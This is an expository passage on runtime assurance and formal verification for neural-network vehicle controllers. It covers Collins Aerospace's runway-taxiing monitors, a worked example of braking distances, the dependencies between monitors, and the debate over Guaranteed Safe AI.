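The vehicle stays safe whatever the network does, provided that it starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, the monitor always switches in time, and the backup works. Proving this doesn't require verifying any property of the network, so the network can be any size. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems. It cites Auto GCAS, which takes control from a human pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Auto GCAS contains no neural network, so it is a precedent for the architecture but not for using it to guard a network.

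#### An aircraft on a runway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a version that Collins Aerospace built for aircraft taxiing. As with TaxiNet, the steering relies on a network that reads camera images. Three monitors also estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. One uses satellite navigation, one uses conventional image processing to look for the painted line, and one uses inertial sensors. The system selects the monitor with the most reliable estimate and issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. Its developers generated the selection and command logic from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness.

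An invented example shows why SLOW is useful. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline. It travels at 10 metres per second, points 10 degrees away from the line and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The monitor's estimate may be off by 1 metre, and braking starts half a second after the command.

| | 10 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement before braking starts | 0.9 m | 0.4 m |
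| Sideways movement while braking | 4.3 m | 1.1 m |
| Allowance for the monitor's error | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Distance from the centreline at which HALT is needed | 1.8 m | 5.5 m |

At full speed, the monitor has to stop the aircraft when it is only slightly off the line. At half speed, the monitor can wait until the aircraft is 5.5 metres from the line, which gives the network time to correct its estimate. This leads to fewer stops, which matters because an aircraft standing on a runway is itself a hazard.

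The developers tested the system by deliberately using badly trained networks. They took one network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and took another trained only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure its failure rate.

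In simulations by Fremont and colleagues, an aircraft using the original TaxiNet network left the runway in 9.1% of runs. To reduce that to one run in a million, a monitor could miss at most one in 91,000 of these dangerous runs. Demonstrating this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 270,000 such runs without a single miss.

#### What the monitor depends on

The three monitors are not fully independent. The image-processing monitor needs a view of the same centreline as the network, so low sun could mislead both. Its estimate also resets the satellite-based position, and the inertial monitor starts from whichever of those two estimates is better, so a 3-metre error in the image processing could spread to the other two monitors. The inertial estimate also drifts quickly on its own. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration shifts the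 estimated position by 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

Cofer asks whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, since satellite navigation can locate the aircraft without a camera, and stopping is usually a safe backup. Monitoring a pedestrian detector is harder, because catching missed pedestrians may require a second perception network. Even SMIRK's anomaly detector, which only had to catch false detections, added more errors than it removed.

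Proofs about networks and runtime assurance can support each other. A backup controller is small enough to verify, and a main network proven to rarely need correcting would trigger fewer interventions. Seshia and colleagues also recommend deriving the assumptions behind a proof in a form that the vehicle can check as it drives. The proof then covers the vehicle only while those checks succeed, and a backup takes over when they fail.

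### Proofs about the physical world

A similar dispute concerns powerful AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such systems come with a *world model* that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proposal follows earlier advice from Seshia, a co-author, to specify effects on the world instead of the network's outputs.

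Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world. He argues that, for the threats that worry people most, nobody can build an accurate enough model or measure the starting conditions well enough. Nora Ammann (2025) defends Guaranteed Safe AI in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a useful world model only has to describe what matters for the application and can represent its own uncertainty.

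Vehicles provide evidence for both sides. The crosswind proof uses a world model that limits sensor error and changes in the wind, and engineers can measure how well these limits hold. The emergency braking proof also uses a world model, but the images it generated differed considerably from the simulator's, and nobody has bounded how much they differ from a real camera's. Ammann's reply is therefore stronger for a vehicle's motion than for its camera images. Dickson's objection also applies to the crosswind car, because a stronger gust than the model allows would invalidate the proof, but a wind gauge could detect the gust.
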